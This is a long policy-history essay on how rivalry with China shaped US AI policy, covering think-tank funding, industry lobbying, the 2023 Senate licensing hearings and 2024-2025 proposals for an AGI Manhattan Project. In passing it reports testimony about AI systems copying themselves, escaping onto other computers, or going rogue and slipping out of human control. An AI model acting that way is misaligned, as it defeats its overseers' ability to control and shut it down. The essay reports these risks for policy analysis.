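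Both approaches support the same chip controls, but they differ on rules for American laboratories. If advanced models are dangerous in themselves, it makes sense to monitor the laboratories that train them. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped to draft the reporting requirements in Biden's executive order on AI. Someone concerned only about China has no reason to want such rules and may think they help Beijing. In 2026 AEI accused Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of giving China "unwitting assistance" by proposing a moratorium on AI data centres. Experts quoted in Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* said it was far-fetched to think China was meaningfully driving the opposition to data centres. One of them, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, said Chinese state media usually exploit existing divisions.

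### Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan

Jason Matheny was one of three officials who connected CSET to Biden's technology policy. He had worked on existential risk at Oxford and then run the intelligence agencies' advanced research office. He founded CSET in 2019 and served on NSCAI before joining the White House in 2021. He left to lead RAND in July 2022, three months before the chip controls came out, so he could have shaped their preparation but not the final decisions.

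Matheny's interest in catastrophic risks from technology lasted from Oxford to RAND, which counts against the theory that officials take their views from their agencies. But he founded one of the organisations he worked for, and others chose him knowing his interests, so he seldom held a job that would have pushed him to change his mind.

Tarun Chhabra came to the subject from China strategy. At the Brookings Institution he worked on China's global ambitions with Rush Doshi, who also later joined Biden's staff. Chhabra then moved to CSET, ran technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, and went to Anthropic to work on national security after Biden left office.

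Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber conflict, wrote *The AI Triad* (2020) at CSET. He described AI as a combination of data, algorithms and computing power, and considered which of them a government could best control. He favoured computing power as the target for export controls. He later became Biden's special adviser on AI. In March 2025 he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that systems fitting the description of AGI would quite likely arrive during Trump's presidency, though he disliked the term. The interview is good evidence of what a central official believed by the end of Biden's term, but not of what he believed in 2022.

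### Open Philanthropy and the Horizon fellowships

Much of this work had the same funder. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025, distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. One of its main concerns is the risk of global catastrophe, including from advanced AI. It gave $55 million to start CSET, and it gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biological threats. It had earlier given OpenAI $30 million, according to Transformer.

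It also backed the Horizon fellowships, which placed people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Congressional offices have small staffs and few AI experts, so a fellow whose salary someone else pays appeals to them.

Some people who feared AI itself also supported measures against China. They reasoned that responsible developers with a large lead would have time to work on safety, whereas developers with a rival a few months behind may feel they have to release a risky model. Some also feared what an authoritarian government would do with very powerful AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic drew on these concerns in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which proposed an "entente" of democracies that would build advanced AI quickly while keeping key chips from its rivals. The entente would then offer other countries a share of the benefits if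 they stopped competing with it. Amodei credited the idea to a RAND draft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case that year.

The argument about time works only if the leaders use their lead to slow down. Restrictions could also make the rival try harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel forced to race if the idea of an AI race takes hold, even if it is not racing now. The Cairo Review argues that once people came to see AGI as a strategic weapon, slowing China and speeding up American companies became parts of the same policy. Speeding up American companies was a poor result for anyone who had started out worried about the speed of development.

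Other critics object to the funding. Politico reported in October 2023 on Horizon fellows working on AI policy in Congress. Its sources complained that the network drew attention from harms already happening, such as discrimination, and favoured rules that would suit the largest laboratories. Horizon replied that it did not direct its fellows' work. Open Philanthropy had close ties to one of those laboratories, Anthropic, which its founder and former chief executive joined in 2025. But a 2019 grant to study AI and security did not commit its recipients to supporting chip controls in 2022, and much of Open Philanthropy's other money went to technical research on AI safety.

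### What companies gained from the race

*When the Chips are Down* (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, 2026) traces how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Liu's companion article in Transformer collects many cases from congressional testimony, advertisements, submissions to government and earlier journalism. Cases like these can show that companies used the argument and stood to gain from it, but not how often companies relied on other arguments or whether a decision would have gone differently without the China argument.

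Hashim edits Transformer, and Coefficient Giving funds both Transformer and the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. The funding does not all support one side, because the article criticizes ideas that came partly from CSET and RAND.

The argument that regulating technology companies would set America back against China was first made about issues other than AGI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in fields such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. Three years later, twelve former security officials signed a letter against antitrust bills that would have limited the largest technology companies. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that were linked to those companies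 or received money from them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, finds the same argument in fights over antitrust, data privacy and public support for AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, describes a different argument from one chief executive, who cited China as an example of the kind of state regulation America should avoid.

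Sam Altman's reported claim in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was unusual for its time in mentioning AGI. Military suppliers mostly talked about AI in war. While Palantir and Scale AI were pressing the Pentagon to spend more, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022. In January 2025 Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that America "must win the AI war".

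Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both opposed SB 1047, California's safety-testing bill, in 2024. The AI Now Institute points out that this was a reversal for OpenAI, since Altman had told the Senate 15 months earlier that regulation was "essential". But Anthropic concluded that the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both chambers passed the bill despite the warning that it would help China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly because it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people would use them. The warning about China may have added to the pressure on him.

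OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House on Trump's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times. Transformer found that OpenAI used China to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and freedom to train on copyrighted work. Most of these proposals would benefit OpenAI even if China had no AI industry. For example, publishers and authors were already suing the company over its training data, so a broad copyright exemption would have helped it.

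Companies also paid others to make the argument. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group with funding from Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 about the race with China. It claims that Beijing has a $1.4 trillion plan to dominate technology and uses free AI models as a "Trojan horse". Capitol Weekly's *China has an AI plan* repeated this message to readers in California. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million. It opposes policies that it says would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

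The companies have had plenty of access to the second Trump administration. Among Trump's AI advisers, Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz and Michael Kratsios from Scale AI, while David Sacks had invested in Palantir and xAI. Jacob Helberg, an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, became an under secretary of state. He had co-founded the Hill and Valley Forum, an annual meeting of investors, executives and lawmakers. Black (2025) described politicians and executives there trading advice on winning a cold war with Beijing. Fortune (2026) reported that China came up as a source of anxiety in nearly every session of the 2026 forum.

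### Belief and self-interest

Elsewhere, Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, writing that the story of China racing to superintelligence, and to lasting dominance through it, "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes another passage in which he says that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. That would explain why the story appeals to those companies, since it presents a commercial contest as a national one.

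People can profit from an argument and still believe it. Liu accepts that some advocates have legitimate concerns, and Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, calls Washington's worries genuine but doubts that there is a decisive race to AGI. The best evidence of belief is a position that costs its holder money. Anthropic provided some in September 2025, when it stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world and accepted the loss of revenue. Its support for chip controls is weaker evidence, because it sells no chips and the controls hold back its Chinese competitors.

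Nvidia's position closely matches its interest in sales. It calls export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A trade association whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted tighter controls. Companies probably used an existing fear in Washington where it helped them rather than inventing the rivalry, since the industry would hardly have encouraged a policy that took so many customers from its most valuable supplier. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the old consensus on restricting sales is breaking down partly because technology companies now want to grow abroad.

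### Does the argument persuade anyone?

Lobbyists and their critics both think that invoking China helps sway policymakers. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their tone when he brings up China. Hashim told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot "because it works". Samm Sacks called it an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." But Andreessen has an interest in appearing persuasive, and lobbyists might keep using a weak argument because their clients like it.

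Politicians of both parties have called for America to beat China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both doing so at a Senate hearing on AI in May 2025. Cantwell does not oppose regulation, however, and has supported federal AI standards.

For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 state legislators about AI policy. They assigned the messages at random to separate the effect of a message from what legislators already thought. Some legislators received a story, others expert information, and a comparison group only a description of the think tank. Some messages stressed ethics and others economic competition. The Schiffs measured interest by recording who clicked on links or signed up for a webinar. Stories attracted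 about as much interest as expert information, and both attracted more than the plain description.

The result makes it plausible that a vivid story about a race could get AI onto a legislator's agenda without much technical evidence. But clicks measure attention rather than agreement, and the experiment did not test whether the threat of Chinese AGI could change a vote.

The American public seems to want AI safety rules despite the rivalry with China. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. That July, the Senate similarly voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of the moratorium had argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China win.

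## The opening for catastrophic risk in Congress in 2023, and why it faded

In 2023, AI safety rules had support in the Senate as well as among the public. For several months, senators from both parties discussed licensing the most capable models, and the heads of leading laboratories told them the danger was real.

### What was on offer

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held the first of a series of hearings on rules for AI. Its chairman was Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and its senior Republican was Josh Hawley of Missouri. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University.

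According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman wanted a new agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Models would have to pass safety tests, such as a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers, and independent auditors would check the results. He thought the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence was by the amount of computing used to train them, but he preferred to go by what a model could do, such as help create new biological agents.

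Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. Lindsey Graham, its senior Republican, compared AI to nuclear power and agreed with Altman about licences. Montgomery, however, opposed a new agency and wanted to regulate particular uses of AI. Hawley preferred to let people sue the companies, because he expected them to capture any agency.

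The senators also spent little time on catastrophe. Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman talked about jobs too. After Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said that the industry might cause significant harm to the world. Near the end, Hawley listed the risks he had noted: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections.

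Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Altman and several Chinese researchers signed it. The statement was short enough for people with different views to sign, but it contained no proposal that Congress could enact.

The subcommittee's next hearing, on 25 July, dealt much more with catastrophe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that within two or three years AI might supply all the missing steps for a large biological attack (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Anthropic had spent six months studying this with biosecurity experts, and found that existing models could already fill in some of the steps, though unreliably. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought human-level AI might be a few years or a few decades away. He estimated that the right rules could cut the chance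 of a rogue AI by a factor of perhaps 100, but didn't explain how he reached the number. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted developers to withdraw any system that broke certain rules, and to install a switch to shut down any system that copied itself or broke into other computers.

People took different things from that hearing. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, remarked on how much of it concerned extinction and related dangers. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, summarised his questions as being about Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and jobs moving abroad.

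On 8 September Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law. An independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. Companies would be liable for harm and would have to disclose how their models worked and where they failed. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, supported licensing at a hearing four days later. At the same hearing, William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said uncontrollable AGI was science fiction. No licensing bill based on the framework reached a vote.

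That hearing took place the day before the first of Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums (Miller 2023, in *Transcript*). Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, worked with one other Democrat and two Republicans to organise nine of these closed meetings between September and December. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Altman came to the first, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates. When Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand, but the question was too general to commit anyone to anything. The eighth forum, in December, was about long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios", and the ninth was about national security.

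The executive branch moved faster. Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit on AI safety in Britain. It required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the main threshold, so the rule was aimed at its successors. Biden imposed these requirements under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order let the government demand information but gave it no power to stop a release.

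### China's part in the discussion

China came up throughout these events, though often as a reason to regulate. When Schumer launched his initiative in June 2023, he warned that the Chinese Communist Party might set the rules for AI if America did not.

At the May hearing, Graham told Altman that no world body would work unless it dealt with China. Altman replied that a world body might not be necessary. He thought the United States could use its power over chips and AI companies to get other countries to accept common standards. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that Beijing wanted AI to reinforce the party's values. When Peter Welch of Vermont asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman named two risks. One was that rules would burden small companies. The other was a familiar argument against regulation, that America might slow its industry so much that "China or somebody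 else makes faster progress". Blumenthal, who had attended classified briefings on AI as a member of the Armed Services Committee, called the threats from adversaries urgent but put off discussing them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

The subject came up again in July, in connection with chips. Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain and keep the technology from "bad actors", and his second was compulsory testing. He presented them as one plan, arguing that a protected lead would give the country "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". Hawley took up the first part and asked whether to ban components made in China. Amodei said he knew little about that and worried more about where American technology ended up. Hawley then asked what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production, and concluded that the United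 States should decouple from China wherever it could along the supply chain.

The other two witnesses were less worried about China. Russell had visited Chinese AI institutions the month before and thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat. He said China had mostly built inferior copies of American systems, and he named Britain as the closest competitor. His assessment looked wrong only 18 months later, when DeepSeek released R1. Hendrix records that Bengio wanted to agree safety rules with China but work only with allies on defences against rogue AI. Blumenthal noted that China seemed to agree that AI should not control the use of nuclear weapons.

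The September framework also included export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China and Russia. In December, Huey-Meei Chang, a China specialist from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, joined Bengio and Russell at Schumer's forum on doomsday scenarios.

In 2023 many people treated safety rules and restrictions on China as parts of the same policy, although only the restrictions were already in force.

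### The fading, document by document

In April 2024 the Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King proposed a narrower plan to Schumer's group. It covered only extreme risks, by which they meant AI helping people to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or to carry out cyberattacks. It left out jobs, bias, misinformation and the danger of losing control of AI. The government would monitor large sales of computing hardware and the training of the biggest models, and developers would need a licence before release. The senators were willing to give this work to the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a coordinating body or a new agency.

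Schumer's group published its roadmap on 15 May 2024, about a year after Altman's first hearing. Its most concrete proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence. The figure came from the National Security Commission on AI, which had wanted the money to keep America ahead of China. On risk, the group mostly asked committees to consider legislation. It also asked them to define AGI, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and design a policy to match, but it put this request in the national security chapter, near a passage on export controls for powerful AI systems.

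Romney's group, now with the Democrat Maggie Hassan, introduced a bill on 19 December 2024. Under it, an office in the Commerce Department would review the largest models for the same four dangers and could keep an unsafe one off the market. The bill was close to the April framework in substance, but its sponsors called it the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. They had written it for a Congress that Republicans were about to control, so the name reflects what they thought would attract votes more than what they feared. In Jacobson and colleagues' terms, they were shopping for a friendlier subsystem. The new framing didn't help, at least in the time they had. Romney retired two weeks later, and the bill expired with that Congress.

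### Altman in 2023 and 2025

Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, this time to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, had named the hearing "Winning the AI Race".

| Subject | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A new agency should license the most capable models | Requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for America's lead |
| Safety standards | Models should have to pass set tests, with independent audits | Government standards could help but were not necessary |
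| China | A country that might gain if America regulated badly | A close competitor, with America not far ahead |
| American chips | A source of power that could help the United States set global standards | A product to spread abroad; he welcomed the end of Biden's Diffusion Rule |

The contrast is partly due to the two committees asking Altman different questions. He had also talked about American leadership in 2023, and in 2025 he still said he wanted sensible regulation, provided it did not slow American companies down. But he had reversed himself on licensing, which is hard to explain given his earlier reasoning. In 2023 he told Senator Mazie Hirono that licences were meant for the more powerful systems that would come as companies approached AGI, not for the models of the day. By 2025 the models were much more capable, so his case for licences should have become stronger.

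### Explanations for the fading

One explanation is that no disaster had happened to make safety rules urgent, though legislators were willing to act on predictions about China. Congress often acts after a crisis, and Durbin remarked in May 2023 that the Senate was designed to slow things down. The witnesses in July described future harms, and Amodei told senators to focus on 2025 and 2026. By the time the roadmap came out, legislators had seen deepfakes and chatbots that made things up, but no attack that anyone could blame on a frontier model. China had not built AGI either, but the government still restricted its chips, and Congress had forced the sale of TikTok because of what Beijing might do with it.

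The Senate's plans had shrunk before the 2024 election. The roadmap, with its emphasis on spending, came out six months before the vote, while Democrats still controlled the Senate. Much changed after the election, starting with Donald Trump's revocation of Biden's order, but the approach of the election probably mattered more than the result. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had warned in July 2023 that without quick action the subject could decay into partisanship and inaction. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans would not support meaningful regulation of AI because they wanted to preserve American dominance. Republicans had run the House since January 2023, so a licensing law would have needed their votes at any point in these two years.

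Companies also changed their position, which helps explain why the licensing idea did not recover but can't explain why it stalled. Altman is the clearest case. He and Microsoft both supported licensing in 2023, when the Blumenthal-Hawley framework failed to advance. OpenAI opposed California's safety bill in August 2024, after the roadmap. By March 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes, OpenAI was telling the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. Company lobbying against regulation had grown too. Some companies had never wanted a licensing agency, as IBM made clear at the first hearing.

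Legislators who wanted to wait could find an expert to justify it. Marcus guessed in May 2023 that AGI might be 50 years away, while Bengio told the same subcommittee in July that human-level AI might take only five. Dally dismissed the idea that it could escape control. At Schumer's eighth forum, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who thought such fears overblown, sat alongside Bengio and Russell. Experts disagreed less about policy. Marcus doubted that AGI was close but still wanted something like the drug approval process, in which a company must show that a product is safe before selling it widely. Experts have disagreed just as openly about chip controls, but officials tightened them anyway. Disagreement seems to matter most when a measure also has powerful opponents, who can cite the experts who agree with them.

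There is better evidence that no committee had sole charge of the subject. At the time of the May hearing, Klobuchar was working on election bills as chair of the Rules Committee, and Coons was planning hearings on patents and copyright. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said that Commerce and Judiciary would both have to decide what to do about privacy. Alex Padilla of California was moving between that hearing and a Homeland Security hearing on the government's use of AI. By late July the Judiciary Committee alone had held five hearings on AI that year, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). The roadmap then sent the work back to all these committees.

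But an issue can benefit from having no clear owner. Jacobson and colleagues link the early agreement in state legislatures partly to AI's lack of an "obvious institutional home". Schumer also controlled the Senate's schedule and had made AI a personal project, so with enough votes he could have brought a bill to the floor. Divided jurisdiction slowed the Senate down, but it probably did not decide the result.

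The most convincing explanation is that Congress had neither a ready tool nor a budget for the problem. The chip controls of 2022 had needed no new law or agency. Creating a licensing agency would have required 60 votes in the Senate and a majority in a Republican House, and the agency would then have needed money and scientists. Blumenthal told the May hearing that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked resources. Russell estimated that AGI start-ups were receiving about $10 billion a month, which he put at ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation.

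Biden's order supports this explanation, because it went about as far as an old law allowed and required only reporting. But the order is also the best evidence against the explanation, because officials who wanted to act on safety did find a tool, and the Romney group showed that an existing department could do the testing. Congress could have extended the order's powers by statute, as it had written new export-control powers in 2018. It had less reason to, because the costs would have fallen on American companies, which could lobby against the law. Export controls also cost American companies money, but most of those companies sold chips, and the developers of leading models stood to gain.

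### What did not disappear

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to put them through an Energy Department testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. The tests would cover loss of control and use by foreign adversaries. Using an existing department avoided the new agency that Hawley had distrusted, but the bill's demands on American developers were as strict as most of what the two senators had discussed in 2023.

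The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 against a ban on state AI laws is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe. The House had passed a ten-year version of the ban that May. Blackburn led the effort to remove it in the Senate, mainly to protect musicians and children, and many of the laws at stake dealt with similar matters. At the May 2023 hearing, she had pressed Altman about an OpenAI program that could imitate the country singer Garth Brooks. The opposition was also smaller than the margin suggests, because Cruz, who had led the push for the ban, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. Still, he had not won over enough Republicans to keep it, even with the argument about China.

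## The proposals for an AGI Manhattan Project, 2024–2025

While senators were losing interest in licensing AI laboratories, a few people began to argue that the government should help build AGI, on the model of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that made the first atomic bombs. These proposals are the most direct test of whether the China-competition coalition took up AGI in particular, because they named it as the goal. Worries about AI in general could explain most of the chip rules and nearly all of the Pentagon's AI budget.

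### From trend lines to a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to get AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intentions. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking sensitive documents, according to Rose-Hulman course slides, *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024). Two months later he published a 165-page online essay, *Situational Awareness*.

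Aschenbrenner's argument starts from trend lines. In the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, he wrote, OpenAI's models went from the level of a preschool child to that of a smart high-school student. According to his summary of the causes, reproduced in Bmann Consulting's *Article*, the computing power used for training grew by about half an order of magnitude (a little more than threefold) a year, and better algorithms had about the same effect again. Together they come to a factor of ten a year, or 10,000 in four years. Aschenbrenner added gains from "unhobbling", such as letting a chatbot use tools, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

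Aschenbrenner reasoned that AGI systems would take over AI research and soon produce superintelligence, which would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He thought China was still in the race and could catch up by stealing. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. In a summary for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he wrote that no start-up could handle superintelligence, so the government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagined the leading laboratories merging voluntarily, Congress spending trillions on chips and electricity, and democracies forming a coalition.

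The essay was both a forecast and a proposal, and one can accept the forecast without the proposal. The trends describe how much computing goes into a model, but they don't show that a country with a year's lead would keep it for good. Dubach (2026) checked the predictions in May 2026 in a blog post, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones were not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not approved the money, and export controls had loosened. Aschenbrenner had meanwhile started a hedge fund to invest in AI, and Fortune (2025) put the fund's size at $1.5 billion.

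### The Commission's paragraph

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The full proposal is only a paragraph long. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, quoted it in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. It asks for two specific measures:

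- **Contracts.** The executive branch would get money and broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Agencies usually depend on annual budgets, so a company with a large data centre to build would otherwise be gambling on next year's vote.
- **Priority.** The defense secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the Pentagon's system for ranking orders. If Microsoft and the project both wanted the same Nvidia chips, Nvidia would have to supply the project first, even if Microsoft had ordered earlier. The government would still have to pay, and could not seize the chips.

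Ball thought the rating could also cover existing chips in data centres, the models themselves and electrical transformers, which would bring the government close to controlling the industry. He guessed that the cost might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The Commission did not specify a budget, a deadline or an agency to run the project.

When Axios asked two commissioners in February 2025 what they had in mind, Michael Kuiken said the project would work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. ThePrint reported that another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had given faster permits for data centres as a more modest example of partnership between government and industry. The proposal was vague enough for commissioners to agree on easily, but a member of Congress would have had to settle nearly everything in it before writing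 a bill.

### The evidence of a Chinese race

Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for support for this claim in the Commission's report and found none. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he counted a handful of references to AGI in 793 pages, all in passages recommending the project. Ball also found no support for the claim in the report, although it has a detailed section on competition with China over AI. He suspected that some of the commissioners had inserted the paragraph as a trial balloon. Kuiken told Axios that he had proposed the idea to his colleagues, which partly fits Ball's suspicion.

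The report did contain evidence of strong competition. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the Commission considered the two countries "neck and neck" in critical technologies, with the lead varying by technology. It also noted that Beijing wanted to lead the world in AI. Lovely replied that China's 2017 plan had set a target of one trillion yuan for the AI industry by 2030, only slightly above what market analysts expected, and that a government planning for AGI would have expected far more. This is at best suggestive, because officials in 2017 could not have known what language models would do. Lovely wanted evidence from the people who said China was racing, and did not claim to have shown that it wasn't. His confidence in them fell when he found that the report called OpenAI "a closed model".

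He also found the Commission's definition of AGI unusable because it combines two different standards. It describes systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but also says they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Officials therefore could not have said when the project had succeeded.

Kuiken's defence did not depend on evidence of a race, because he told Axios that the United States should assume China would surprise it rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than they had thought. DeepSeek had just released R1, which made this sound prescient. But R1 came from a private company, and it was evidence of Chinese ability, not of a state project to reach AGI. Kuiken's rule is also nearly impossible to refute, because a lack of evidence becomes another reason to hurry. Such a rule may be acceptable for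 a cheap precaution, but not for one that might cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

When Axios raised the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken accepted that there were risks to confront on the way but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. His answer assumes that whichever government builds AGI will control it, which people who fear AGI itself dispute. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chairman, worried more about complacency while China "surged ahead".

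### The threat of sabotage

A more damaging objection came from people who shared the Commission's concern with security. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Wang headed Scale AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reasoned that a country close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, either by using it to dominate them or by losing control of it. The rivals would therefore try to stop that country. They could start with spying, move on to cyberattacks that covertly spoil a training run, and, as a last resort, attack data centres or power stations. A national AGI project with an enormous data centre in the desert would be hard to hide and easy to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors called the resulting standoff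 "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes as an adaptation of mutual assured destruction. They thought fear of sabotage could deter any country from trying for a monopoly.

The argument has gaps. A rival can see a missile launch but may not be able to tell how close a laboratory is to superintelligence, especially if the final advance is in software. Bombing a data centre in Texas would also be an act of war, so the threat may not be believable. And if Beijing feared American superintelligence enough to attack a federal project, it would have much the same reason to attack a private one such as OpenAI's. The main difference is that a federal project would remove any doubt about American intentions.

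According to Hatz, the paper's other two parts were about strengthening American competitiveness and keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors. The paper showed that a person could support competition with China, chip controls and a strong military and still think a race for AGI made the country less safe.

### An atomic bomb and a commercial product

In the 1940s the government was the only customer for an atomic bomb. The bomb had one use, and no company would have built the factories at its own expense. American AI companies, by contrast, compete with each other and sell their models to anyone who will pay. Ball compared AGI to electricity, which every modern army needs but nobody considers a weapon, and asked whether a Manhattan Project for electricity would have made sense.

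The industry did not lack money either. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, roughly $30 billion in today's prices. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper by a member of the Commission's staff, puts AI investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google at $350 billion or more in 2025 alone. Ball had wondered in 2024 whether anybody would need data centres on the scale Aschenbrenner described, but the companies evidently thought so and did not need Congress to pay for them.

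Kuiken also mentioned the Apollo programme, another case of government contracts with industry. Apollo is the better comparison in one respect, because it was public. Aschenbrenner wanted secrecy, but Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes that the key ideas of an AI project would leak too and that rivals would stay close behind. That would leave little time for safety work, which was supposed to be one of the benefits of a lead.

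The bomb project also began as a race against Germany. By late 1944 American investigators had learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but the work continued. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whose comment Lovely reprinted, used this case to ask what the United States would do after reaching AGI a year ahead of China. China would surely start its own programme once everyone knew AGI was possible, and a one-year lead is short. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, during which Washington neither prevented a Soviet bomb nor got Moscow to accept international control.

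Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. She grants that the two technologies differ greatly but still finds the comparison useful, partly because people can learn not to repeat policies that failed for the bomb. This is a reason to study the Manhattan Project, but it gives little support to copying it.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department liked the analogy more than anyone. It had inherited Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, two of the Manhattan Project sites, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the race for AI "the next Manhattan Project". The department offered companies land at its sites for data centres. On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an executive order that launched the Genesis Mission and compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project.

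The order has little in common with the Commission's proposal beyond the comparison to the Manhattan Project. It directs the department to combine its supercomputers and decades of scientific data into one platform, train AI models on the data, and use the models to speed up research.

| | Commission's proposal (2024) | Genesis Mission (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach AGI first | Faster research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and materials |
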